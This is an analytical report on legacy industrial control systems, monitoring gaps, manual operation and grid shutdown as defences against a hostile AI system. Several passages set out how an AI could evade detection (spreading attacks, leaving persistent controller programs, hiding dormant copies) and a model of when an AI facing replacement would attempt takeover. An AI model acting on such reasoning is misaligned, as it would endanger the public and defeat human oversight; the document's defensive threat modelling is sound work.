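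The existing results look very different depending on whether anyone responds to a failed attempt. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs. With the same independent chance at each of ten specific plants and one try at each, it would succeed at all ten about 10% of the time. With up to three tries at each, it would succeed at all ten about 91% of the time, provided nobody responded to the earlier failures.

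## Missing monitoring and unpatched devices

Staff can respond to a failed attempt only if they notice it. They often wouldn't notice one on old industrial equipment, because the equipment records little and a hostile command can look like an operator's. An AI system could exploit this, but it couldn't copy itself onto the equipment, because an old controller has far too little memory to hold a large model.

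### Why intrusions go unseen

Office computers typically record who logged in and which programs ran, and investigators can read those records months later. Many old controllers keep only a short list of faults, or nothing at all. The commands they receive exist only as traffic on the plant's network, which is lost unless a separate device copies it. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the company's latest yearly report, says this is why owners without live monitoring can't work out afterwards what happened.

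Owners can't simply install security software on the controller either. Vendors write that software for ordinary operating systems, but an old controller runs one control program and has little memory or processing time to spare. So owners have to monitor the surrounding network, which is difficult if they don't know what is on it. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset.

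Even a full record of the traffic might not reveal an attack, because a command to stop a pump is the same whoever sends it. In 56% of Dragos' penetration tests (break-ins requested by the owner), the testers misused tools already on the network without setting off an alert. To catch this, somebody has to notice that a permitted action came at an odd time or from an odd place.

An equipment problem is often the first sign of an intrusion. According to Dragos, 30% of its incident-response cases began with an operational problem that the owner couldn't explain, and 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when such a problem should lead to a cyber investigation. The engineers at Petro Rabigh were in a fairly common position when they took the first Triton shutdown for a malfunction.

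An engineer who always looks for a broken part when a fault is unexplained isn't necessarily careless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has 20 unexplained faults a year and that one in 200 is an attack. The engineer would be wrong about once in ten years. An AI system whose mistakes resembled ordinary faults would benefit from this habit, even at a plant with good monitoring.

### How much owners can see

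Dragos' monitoring figures, like its network separation figures, cover only its own clients, and the company sells monitoring. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026), a separate page of headline figures, puts visibility even lower but doesn't explain how the company counted. The SANS Institute has less of a stake in monitoring products. Its 2026 survey covered 696 practitioners, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). The table also includes a figure from the same survey reported in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026).

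| Finding | Share | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate OT network monitoring | 46% | Dragos' assessments |
| "Visibility" | 30% | OT networks, by Dragos' count |
| Full visibility of IT and OT at every stage of an attack | 13% | Survey respondents, from Muncaster |
| Detection within 24 hours | 41% | Incidents in the survey, from Zorz |

The first three figures differ mainly because they are based on different standards. A plant could monitor its control network adequately and still be unable to follow an intruder through every stage of an attack. By any of these standards, though, most owners fall short.

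Detection may not have slowed in 2026, although Zorz reports that it did, for the first time since SANS began tracking it. Zorz says the share of incidents caught within 24 hours fell from more than half in 2024 and 2025, but SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) put the 2025 share at "nearly half". Only about 70 organisations in the 2025 survey had suffered an incident, compared with about 240 in 2026, so a drop from just under half to 41% could easily be chance.

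The survey also leaves out undetected intrusions. Counting them would lower the 41% and raise the share of organisations with an incident in the past year, which was 34%, up from 22% in 2025. Some of that increase could come from owners detecting intrusions they would once have missed.

Catching an intruder within 24 hours may be too slow against an AI system. In the laboratory tests on real controllers, the agents had only an hour, and the best one usually succeeded. A plant could therefore lose its pumps before it detected the intrusion. Detection within a day would be much more effective against an AI system trying to run the plant for months.

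Better monitoring seems to help. Robert M. Lee, who runs Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that organisations with comprehensive visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Those organisations probably also have more staff and better backups, so monitoring may account for only part of the difference. Ransomware is also relatively easy to notice, because the attackers eventually demand a ransom. Intruders who want nothing from the owner can stay hidden for much longer.

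### Littleton, 2023

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments is a small public utility that serves two towns in Massachusetts. In February 2023, Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China, got into its network. CyberInsider reports that the group stayed for more than 300 days and that the FBI alerted the utility just before Thanksgiving. Even if the group got in on 1 February, Thanksgiving was only 295 days later, so the total probably includes some time after the warning.

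The utility had installed Dragos' monitoring platform in August but had not yet fully connected it to the service in which Dragos' analysts look for intruders. On this account, partial monitoring ran for about three months without revealing a group that was already inside. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which the utility noticed the breach itself.

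According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a news article on the case, the separation between the utility's networks kept the hackers out of the OT network. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* (2025) says that they broke in to collect data on OT systems. They could have found such data without reaching the OT network, since office computers often hold drawings and settings for plant equipment. The headline of SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* suggests that they were in the grid, which makes it easy to overstate how close they came to the machinery.

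The hackers went unseen in the ordinary office network, where security software can run and computers can keep logs. They got in through a year-old flaw in a firewall. Evidently, a small utility with few staff can miss intruders even when no legacy equipment is involved. The network separation did hold the hackers back, at least for the time being. WaterISAC relays Dragos' conclusion that the intrusion was part of a Chinese effort to establish access to American infrastructure for later use, and data about a plant's equipment would make a later attack on that plant easier to design.

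### Altered displays and alarms, 2026

Since at least March 2026, hackers affiliated with Iran have disrupted controllers at American water utilities, energy companies and local governments. The hackers changed both the controllers' programs and the information on operators' screens, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory that the FBI and six other agencies published in April and updated on 22 July.

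At one victim, the altered program still did its normal job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that changes had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to operators. The actual outcomes were milder, with operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

A change like this would be worrying at the Emma Street Well in Guelph, where the pump's alarms and most of its interlocks depend on one controller's program. Anyone who rewrote that program could remove all of these protections at once.

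These hackers came closer to the most demanding aim in the earlier scale of attacks, altering a process without anyone noticing. They had also stolen controllers' program files, which would help with that. The agencies eventually found the changes, so the concealment did not last.

According to the advisory, the problem was that the controllers were open to the internet and poorly configured. Their age explains little, since a new controller in the same position would also have been at risk.

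### Minnesota, July 2026

Four days after the agencies updated their advisory, hackers began attacking water systems in Minnesota. On 27 July, an operator in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Crews took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours (McLaughlin 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

Minnesota officials described more than 30 affected systems but far fewer interruptions. Braham said the attackers had shut down the controls for its well and treatment plant, temporarily leaving it with only the water in its tower. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost communication with its water equipment until Tuesday afternoon but kept the system running. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) quotes both cities and the state's IT agency. The agency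 used "impacted" to mean that investigators had confirmed malicious activity involving a system's technology, whether or not water service was disrupted. South St. Paul said in MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) that the attack had "affected certain automated controls" but that its services remained fully operational.

State officials had not named a culprit by the end of that week. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, according to unnamed officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) noted that Minnesota had not publicly said what type of controller was involved or how the attackers got in, so they may not have used the same methods as the hackers in the federal advisory.

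A stopped pump is hard to miss, so Braham's operator noticed the problem without any special monitoring, but only after the pump had stopped.

The timing also exposed the attack. Braham's officials learned from state IT staff that other towns had the same problem, and attacks in at least seven states soon came to light. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, lists effects such as lost pressure, flooding and boil-water notices, though officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe. If someone had spread the same attacks over two years, each town might have replaced a controller without investigating further. An AI system could spread out its attacks this way only if it didn't need the effects to happen together.

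State officials across the country told McLaughlin that they still had a lot of work to do on monitoring local systems for hackers, and that water utilities lacked the money and expertise to do it alone.

### The patching gap

AI systems now find software flaws faster than people fix them, and industrial equipment is some of the slowest to fix. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that a manufacturer has to certify each fix for a water plant's controllers, and that sometimes there is no fix.

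Dragos found that 25% of the security advisories it reviewed in 2025 offered neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk. In several cases, it told a vendor about a flaw that hackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for the vendor to disclose it while attacks continued elsewhere. Owners can't quickly replace the equipment either. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026), security company owner John Strand says they can't even isolate some of these systems without causing serious operational problems.

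Few of these flaws were urgent. Dragos found that hackers were actively exploiting only 4% of them. It thought that 3% needed immediate action, 27% weren't worth fixing at all, and most of the rest could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, such as a stricter firewall.

Although hackers use only 4% of known flaws, a single plant can easily have one of them. If a plant had 50 known flaws, each with an independent 4% chance of being used by hackers, it would have an 87% chance of having at least one that they use. The 4% also reflects which flaws people have found worth the effort. In Forescout's experiment, Claude helped adapt an attack to a second controller for about $536. This suggests that adapting attacks is getting cheaper, so flaws that hackers used to ignore may become worth using.

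A less obvious reason for the low figure is that hackers often don't need a flaw. In the July attacks, they appear to have targeted devices that were open to the internet without further protection, including some that still had their default passwords. A controller that executes any well-formed command will execute a hostile one even with every patch installed. Patching old controllers would therefore do less against an AI system than the size of the backlog implies. Littleton's firewall is a better argument for patching, because a firewall is much easier to update than a controller and protects everything behind it.

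### Whether an old controller could hide an AI system

An AI system could act through an old controller, but it would have to run somewhere else. Suppose the controller has one megabyte of free memory, which is generous. A language model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes up about 500,000 megabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, enough to fill half a million such controllers. A tiny model with a billion parameters would still fill 500 of them, and it would run too slowly to be useful on processors built to switch pumps.

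Some plants have bigger computers, such as the servers that run their SCADA software. A small model might run on one of these unnoticed if the plant's monitoring is poor. A highly capable model would need specialised chips that a waterworks has no reason to own, so it would most likely run in a data centre. There, the AI company might notice what the model was doing, or the data centre's owner might notice that someone was using its chips. Neither is certain, particularly with an open-weight model.

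The model's commands would also have to travel to the plant. In Dragos' headline figures, 56% cannot see below the boundary between IT and OT, so for many owners the best chance of spotting the commands is before they cross it. An AI system that runs elsewhere gives people more places to look, but they may not look there. The hackers in Littleton spent months on the office side of that boundary.

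The best reply to the memory argument is that a small program left on the controller needs no model. In a campaign that began in November 2023, Iranian hackers compromised at least 75 devices in the United States and replaced the valid programs on controllers with their own. The FBI and its partners reported in 2026 that investigators were still finding that code. Some of the machines displayed anti-Israel messages, so the code wasn't well hidden. It probably survived because some owners never checked their devices or never cleaned them up.

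Such a program could outlast the AI system that wrote it. If people shut down a hostile AI system, they would still have to find out which controllers it had changed. Guelph's water system has about 55 controllers. If each took a day to check, one technician would need 11 working weeks, and other cities would want the same specialists at the same time.

Like Stuxnet, such a program could damage equipment but couldn't handle much that its author hadn't foreseen. To run a plant, an AI system would need a working connection to it, which staff could find and cut. The blind-spot claim is therefore much stronger for disrupting a plant than for running one.

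Owners can find small programs on a controller without installing anything on it. CISA recommends checking the running program for unauthorised changes, according to The Hacker News. This also works on old devices if the owner has a trustworthy copy to compare against, but many old plants may not have one. For one manufacturer's controllers, the federal advisory also recommends setting a physical switch to its "run" position, which blocks remote changes to the program. An intruder can't turn that switch over a network, but a technician has to visit the controller to change the program.

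## Running infrastructure by hand and in isolation

Besides blocking changes to a controller's program, a technician on site can often operate the equipment by hand. When the pump switch at Guelph's Emma Street Well is set to Hand, an intruder can't start or stop the pump, even after rewriting the controller's program. At other sites, staff might open a valve that sends water around a failed device, or restart a pump themselves, as crews in Braham, Minnesota, did in July 2026.

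Running a plant by hand limits how long an AI system could keep it stopped, and makes it very difficult for the system to run the plant against the staff's wishes. It rarely prevents the first hour of damage. The protection depends on hand controls that still work and people who know how to use them.

### Four recoveries

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. Operators lost remote control of more than 50 substations, according to SEL, a manufacturer of grid equipment. The hackers also wrecked some of the equipment needed to restore power remotely and flooded a call centre with fake calls. But the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. Crews drove out, found the tripped breakers and restored power within six hours, as E&E News reported in 2016.

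SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the national impact of the outage as low, because it was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's customers. But all three companies were still operating under constraints two months later, when US investigators published their findings in CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

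Closing a breaker is also one of the easier jobs to do by hand. Once it is closed, electricity flows without further adjustment, although somebody still has to watch for overloads. A chemical plant, by contrast, needs constant adjustment. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence that people can restart a grid by hand, but weaker evidence that they could run a more complicated plant that way for weeks.

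In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. It wiped the servers that controlled who could log in to Maersk's network. Maersk had about 150 of these servers, which kept one another up to date. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that only one survived, in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked it offline. Staff carried its data to Britain and used it to rebuild the network. Maersk's chairman later said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and that shipping volume fell by only 20% in the meantime because people did so much of the work by hand. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million.

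Maersk's 150 copies protected it against one server breaking down, but hardly at all against malware that could reach every connected copy. The one copy that happened to be disconnected was more useful than the other 149. An AI system that knew about an offline backup would have a reason to look for someone who could connect it.

In March 2019, ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay. Its smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. The plants that shape aluminium to customers' orders did worse, because they needed order data from the computers. A week later, most of them were producing at 70 to 80% of the normal rate, but one business unit was almost at a standstill. Some plants got help from retired workers who remembered the old methods. The attack cost Hydro roughly $70 million.

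Colonial Pipeline had the least known damage to its control systems, yet it stopped almost completely. The company's precautionary shutdown in 2021 lasted six days and led to fuel shortages and a state of emergency affecting 17 states, according to TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege*. Colonial temporarily ran one section by hand, using fuel that was already nearby.

Manual controls are not much help to an owner who doesn't know which systems to trust. Colonial's managers were willing to stop the whole pipeline on a suspicion, so an AI system trying to cause disruption could break into an office network and leave obvious traces. An AI system trying to operate the pipeline would have to avoid raising suspicion.

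### Whether plants could still do it

The SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 practitioners also asked whether critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said their sites were fully capable of this (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). Another 34% said their sites were partially capable, and 40% didn't know. The remaining 11% presumably said no.

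Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but many security professionals would be monitoring networks while someone else operated the valves. Some of the 40% may work at plants that could run well by hand. The 15% is also self-assessed, and seven companies that sell security products sponsored the survey. The result is best read as a sign that few organisations have checked whether they could run by hand. Only 29% test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them.

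In 2023, according to SANS, 56% of organisations had practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. This doesn't imply a collapse since then, because a plan can count as practised even if it wouldn't last two days. Many ransomware outages last longer than that. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey caused 8 to 30 days of downtime, and another 11% caused one to three months. Hoffman, writing about the previous year's survey, noted that organisations took more than a month to fix almost one in five incidents.

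Senior executives were much more confident. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, all who answered expected production to continue after a complete compromise of the company's IT. Of these, 38% thought isolated control systems could keep it going indefinitely, and 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls. Executives and practitioners could both be right, because losing the office network is less serious than losing central control of the plant. But only 14% of the executives reported routine technical testing, and Jason Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, commented that an untested assumption doesn't count as a capability. Enterprise IT security staff had to take part in attack exercises in 83% of programmes, but plant managers and frontline operators had to in only 58%.

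Crews have also become smaller. Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory told The CyberWire that a process that once needed 100 people working hands-on might now need a handful to guide it. He was explaining why companies automate, so the figures are illustrative. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an attack or put it at severe risk.

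Staffing matters most when a plant has to run by hand continuously. To keep one person at each of its 35 water facilities at all hours, Guelph would need 147 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. Many of those sites could probably run unattended between visits, but a refinery couldn't.

Restarting equipment takes fewer people, but the work still grows with the number of sites. If a crew can visit and restart four substations in six hours, 13 crews could handle 50 substations in that time, about the scale of the Ukrainian attack. If an AI system tripped 5,000 substations at once, the same 13 crews would need about 24 days of round-the-clock work. Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News in 2016 that he thought manual control was easier to maintain in one small region than across several states.

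Direct measurements of lost skill are hard to find. One engineer interviewed by E&E News remembered when utilities employed people who slept at the substation and changed settings when told to. Norsk Hydro could still call its retired workers in 2019. A company that automated in the 1990s will have fewer retirees who know manual operation each year, and a plant that has always been automatic has no such retirees to call.

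### Planning to disconnect

Owners can avoid some of this work by cutting the plant's outside connections while leaving its controllers running. The table compares the options.

| State of the plant | What a remote AI system could still do | What limits how long it can last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connected and automatic | Send commands | Nothing in particular |
| Disconnected and automatic | Rely on programs it had already left inside | Supplies, repairs and hidden dependence on outside systems |
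| Run by hand | Mislead staff who still rely on digital readings | Number of staff, skill and fatigue |
| Shut down | Very little | How long people can go without the service |

In May 2026, CISA released guidance for American operators under CI Fortify, an international programme modelled on Australian advice from 2025. CISA told operators to assume that in a conflict their internet, telephone and vendor connections would be unreliable, and that hackers would already have some access to their OT. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to identify critical customers, such as nearby military bases, decide how much service those customers need, and prepare to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months". CISA also wants them to practise replacing equipment or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails.

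This is far beyond the 48 hours in the SANS question, although running in isolation is easier than running manually as long as the controllers work. The July 2026 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC explains what an operator would have to do, using the example of a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in stages. The company first stops staff from reaching the control system from home, and then from the office. Next, it cuts every link between business systems and OT, and then its less important links to other utilities' control systems. Finally, it isolates its vital systems completely. The agencies want companies to decide in advance what would trigger each stage and to keep a paper copy of the plan.

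They also recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test on one may miss a dependency that several share. For example, a control system might depend on an office server to check passwords or synchronise its clocks. A company that didn't know this could disconnect its plant during an attack and find that its operators couldn't log in. Isolated plants would also compete for fuel, chemicals and repair specialists.

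As with Stuxnet, isolation would be better at preventing an AI from operating infrastructure than from disrupting it, because a program already on a controller would keep running. Staff also have to disconnect in time, and intruders can go unnoticed for months, as they did in Littleton. Companies would probably have to disconnect on a general warning, before seeing anything wrong at their own plants, and accept the cost if nothing happened.

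Some companies can't isolate their systems completely. A utility with widely spread sites may have to use a telephone company's network, in which case the agencies recommend strong encryption on a dedicated device. John Strand, the security company owner who warned about isolating old systems, told The IT Nerd that such advice is good but the industry needed it 15 or 20 years ago. CISA has begun pilot assessments to help operators, but its regional offices, which will do much of this work, have lost staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. The government has approved 329 new hires across the agency.

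Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that an electricity company with too little power can choose which customers to supply, but waterworks aren't designed to do that. A water utility that promised to keep a military base supplied might therefore have to supply the whole town too.

### Safeguards without software

Some engineers want protection that doesn't depend on staff noticing an attack or disconnecting in time. In 2015, the grid security specialists Bochman, Michael Assante and Tim Roxey proposed putting people and non-programmable backup controls back into the most vital parts of the American grid. The Ukrainian blackout came two months later. Senator Angus King then sponsored a bill to study the idea. FCW's *Is analog the answer for securing the grid?* (2016) quotes him as saying that answering hackers only with ever more complex software was "doomed to failure".

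Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* describes several versions of the proposal. Utilities could strengthen their manual backups, keep certain equipment under manual control all the time, or not install some digital controls at all. Roxey was developing a small box to sit between the control system and a large motor or generator and block switching commands that would wreck the machine. The box has no network connection and nobody can reprogram it, so changing what it does requires physical access. An earlier $2 million test, organised by Assante at INL, had shown the danger by destroying a generator with remote signals alone.

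A box like this would protect a city's drinking-water pumps from damage even if an AI system had full control of the software. The AI system could still switch the pumps off, but the city could restart them in hours, whereas it might wait weeks or months for replacements.

*Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014) made nine recommendations for coping with insecure computers. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested using analog equipment alongside digital systems. He told Defense News, in an interview summarised by ExecutiveGov, that even an analog device that only gives information is valuable. An attacker then can't control both the system and what its operators see. At Natanz, where the screens showed normal readings, a gauge with no connection to the control system might have alerted the engineers much earlier. Danzig also wanted to avoid a "digital monoculture",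 in which a single flaw is more likely to expose every site.

With most old equipment, operators have to choose between making it hard for attackers to reach and making it easy to monitor. Adding an analog gauge can improve both security and monitoring, because software can't falsify the gauge and operators keep their digital readings. However, someone still has to compare the gauge with the screen.

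INL has developed these ideas into a method called cyber-informed engineering. *Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on the method, quotes two INL researchers as saying that engineers must assume intruders are already inside. Engineers therefore identify the worst physical outcome and change the design to prevent it or reduce its harm. Emma's hardwired chlorine interlock is a modest example because it doesn't depend on the controller's program.

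Congress passed King's proposal in December 2019 as part of a defence law. Utility Dive reported that the Senate version had included research on "analog and nondigital control systems". The final law required a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories to find new types of weakness and evaluate ways to isolate and defend the most critical systems, according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*.

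The law produced mostly documents and did not put hand switches back into substations. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* (2022) lists 20 new categories of vulnerability, model designs for secure control systems, a searchable table of more than 75 standards and a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering. The published work highlighted in Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* is similar and includes no analog device. The strategy could still influence how engineers design new plants.

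FCW gave the cost of the proposed pilot as $10 million, and E&E News reported $11.5 million for the whole bill. Both figures are far smaller than Maersk's losses, and money for the study was not the main obstacle. The continuing costs would be much greater, because utilities would have to pay people to staff, maintain and practise with equipment they hope never to need.

Critics also doubted the principle. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that pursuing manual control at the expense of better digital defences was "a step backward". In Archer News' *Retro ideas for the smart grid spark controversy*, Nigel Stanley of the testing company TÜV Rheinland called the approach a poor way to address the risk. They have a point about everyday running, because automation prevents many accidents and putting Emma's pump in Hand disables most of its interlocks. The objection is weaker against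 a backup that staff use only in emergencies, or a device like Roxey's, which leaves the automation in place.

Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’* describes how American utilities are working out ways to run the grid without its digital systems. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents large utilities, wants them to keep the mechanical handles that let a person open or close a circuit at a substation. Utilities are well practiced at restoring power after storms. In early 2026, they reconnected 95% of about a million customers within six days of a huge ice storm. But Aaronson warns that an intelligent adversary might also falsify data, so that operators doubt their sensors.

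### Shutting infrastructure down to stop an AI system

Workers at a substation can disconnect power by hand as well as connect it. If an AI system escaped human control, governments might want to cut off its electricity, and these workers could do that even if the AI controlled the grid's software.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a series of responses to losing control of AI. The mildest affect a single data centre at most, for example by isolating one system. More serious incidents would justify shutting down groups of data centres, disconnecting parts of the internet or disabling robots. As a last resort, governments would shut down power and production on a large scale. Gruetzemacher expects this to harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so he would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control permanently.

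He argues that leaders are unlikely to order anything so destructive unless they believe society can survive it. Preparing for blackouts would therefore reduce the risk from AI indirectly, by making leaders more willing to act. A simple model of the decision is that they should order a shutdown if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the emergency is real, *q* is the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *L* is the harm it would prevent and *C* is the harm it would cause. Suppose that losing control would cost 100 units, that a shutdown has a 50% chance of working and that it would cost 40 units. Leaders would then have to be more than 80% sure that the emergency was real. If food stores, backup power and practised crews cut the cost to 5 units, they would only have to be more than 10% sure.

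This could make a great difference, because certainty may come too late. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. But if the estimates were accurate, most shutdowns at 10% would be false alarms. A hostile government, or an AI system that wanted chaos, could also try to fake an emergency.

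Gruetzemacher wants every large power system to have a physical shutdown that people control and nobody can bypass through software. Restarting the system would require two people to prove their identity in person. An old power station with hand-operated breakers may already meet most of the first requirement, while a newer one that people can stop only through a computer might not.

Hand controls help much less in a blackout. A water pump switched to manual can run without its controller, but it still stops when the power fails. A utility in the 15% that can run by hand for more than two days might have only a few hours of generator fuel. Many data centres also have backup generators, so a general blackout could cut off homes and waterworks before it stopped the AI system. Disconnecting the data centres and stopping their fuel deliveries would do far less harm, but the authorities would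 need to know which ones to disconnect.

The shutdown might also have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until people confirmed the threat was gone, and he describes how an AI system might hide dormant copies of itself on consumers' devices. One of his alternatives is to restore power but leave networks disconnected. Plants that had prepared for CI Fortify could cope with this much better than with a blackout because they would have electricity and working controllers. He thinks food supply is probably the easiest place to start preparing for the harsher measures, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he believes no state has acted on that research.

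### Whether resilience would deter an AI system

Gruetzemacher adds that preparation might discourage an AI system from trying to take over. A credible threat of shutdown would make its plans less certain, and it might decide the attempt wasn't worth the risk.

Whether this works depends on what the AI system expects to happen if it doesn't attempt a takeover. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 to it, failure is worth nothing and continuing to cooperate is worth 30. It would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 30%, so preparation that lowered the chance from 40% to 20% would deter it. But if the company planned to replace the AI system next month, cooperation might be worth only 2, and a 20% chance would be high enough for it to make the attempt. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems which know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks.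 People would still benefit from the preparation, because it would have halved the AI system's chance of success.

The time needed to prepare could also weaken deterrence. CISA describes isolation and recovery as goals for the next few years. An AI system that expected society to become harder to overcome would have a reason to act before this work was finished, unless it expected its own abilities to grow faster.

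An AI system that is deterred from an open takeover attempt may choose a quieter one. In AI 2027, the risk of being shut down leads Agent-5 to make itself indispensable instead of attempting a coup. Deterrence in that story gives humanity a couple more years, but humanity uses them in ways that make a shutdown more disruptive and less likely to work.

The threat also has to be believable. An AI system that had read the SANS survey would know that 40% of respondents couldn't say whether their plants would run by hand. It might reasonably conclude that no government would dare turn off the power. Large public exercises would be more convincing than written plans, although they would also show the AI system which towns had failed.

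## Why old technology stays and how fast AI is being added to it

Hand switches and disconnected controllers can obstruct an AI system only as long as owners keep them. Owners replace old equipment slowly, but they don't have to replace it before they add AI. A water utility could connect an AI system to a 30-year-old pump controller through one new computer without changing anything else in the building.

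### Why old equipment lasts

The historian David Edgerton argues that people misjudge technology because they think about its invention rather than its use. In *From innovation to use*, Edgerton (1999) complained that most historians of technology confused technology with innovation and wrote about innovation. In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) adds that the promoters of new technologies too often set the agenda for everyone else.

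Figures on use look very different from a list of inventions. Britain burned far more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s, and the German army used more than two million horses in the Second World War. If industrial equipment follows the same pattern, a controller's age is a poor guide to how many people depend on it. Edgerton's approach is less helpful for predicting when a particular machine will go out of use. According to *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, Shapin's review of the book, Edgerton also thinks that nobody is very good at predicting technological futures. That should apply to predictions that old plants will last, too.

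Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, studied why a better technology can take decades to bring much benefit. According to History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Owners had built multistory factories around a single steam engine, with drive belts that all ran at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

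Devine (1983) found that steam engines provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 78%. He thought this was perhaps the fastest and most complete transition in energy use. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting jump in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

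A plant owner who adds AI to a control room designed for people may also gain little at first and so have no reason to hurry. But an AI system that reads existing sensors and recommends a setting doesn't need a new building, whereas factory owners had to rebuild to get the most out of electric motors.

The economist W. Brian Arthur offered another explanation in 1989. In his model, each buyer gains more from a technology if many others already use it, so an early lead can grow until nobody chooses the alternative, even if the alternative is better. The same reasoning could explain why utilities keep buying equipment that uses insecure protocols. A buyer will choose the old protocol over a secure one if

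*r* × (*n*ₒₗ𝒹 − *n*ₙₑ𝓌) > *g*

where the two *n*s are the numbers of devices the utility already has on each protocol, *r* is the value of compatibility with one more device, and *g* is the advantage of the secure protocol on its own merits. Suppose that *g* is 20 points and *r* is 1 point. A utility with 55 controllers on the old protocol, about as many as Guelph's water system has, would choose the old protocol for its 56th. It would then have even more reason to choose it for the 57th.

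Arthur's historical examples included American nuclear power, where the navy's early choice of light-water reactors for submarines helped that design dominate. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that people rarely get stuck with a clearly worse technology, because somebody can usually profit from organising a switch. A utility could organise its own switch, but it would have to pay for all 55 replacement controllers at once.

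In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies faster. The average includes many poor countries, so it doesn't predict how long a German power station would take to adopt a new technology. It also doesn't measure how long old technology stays in use. A country can start using AI within a year of its invention while its waterworks still run on controllers from the 1990s.

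### San Francisco's floppy disks

San Francisco's light-rail trains run automatically in the subway, under a control system whose software is stored on floppy disks. America's nuclear forces also used floppy disks for decades. *Train Control Upgrade Project*, a web page from the city's transport agency, dates the technology to the 1980s and its installation to 1998. The system was designed to last 20 to 25 years. It communicates with trains through a cable along the track, more slowly than a dial-up modem.

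The old system has stayed partly because it still works. Caltrans, MTC and SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project (Phase 1)* (2025), a request for state funding, describes it as "outdated though functional". But it is getting harder to maintain. SFMTA has asked other transit agencies for spare parts and searched eBay, according to SFBay. TechSpot's *Goodbye floppies* reports that in 2024 the agency's director warned that data on the disks was increasingly at risk of degrading and that there would eventually be a catastrophic failure.

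The whole replacement will cost $700 million and take more than 13 years, on the schedule in the funding request.

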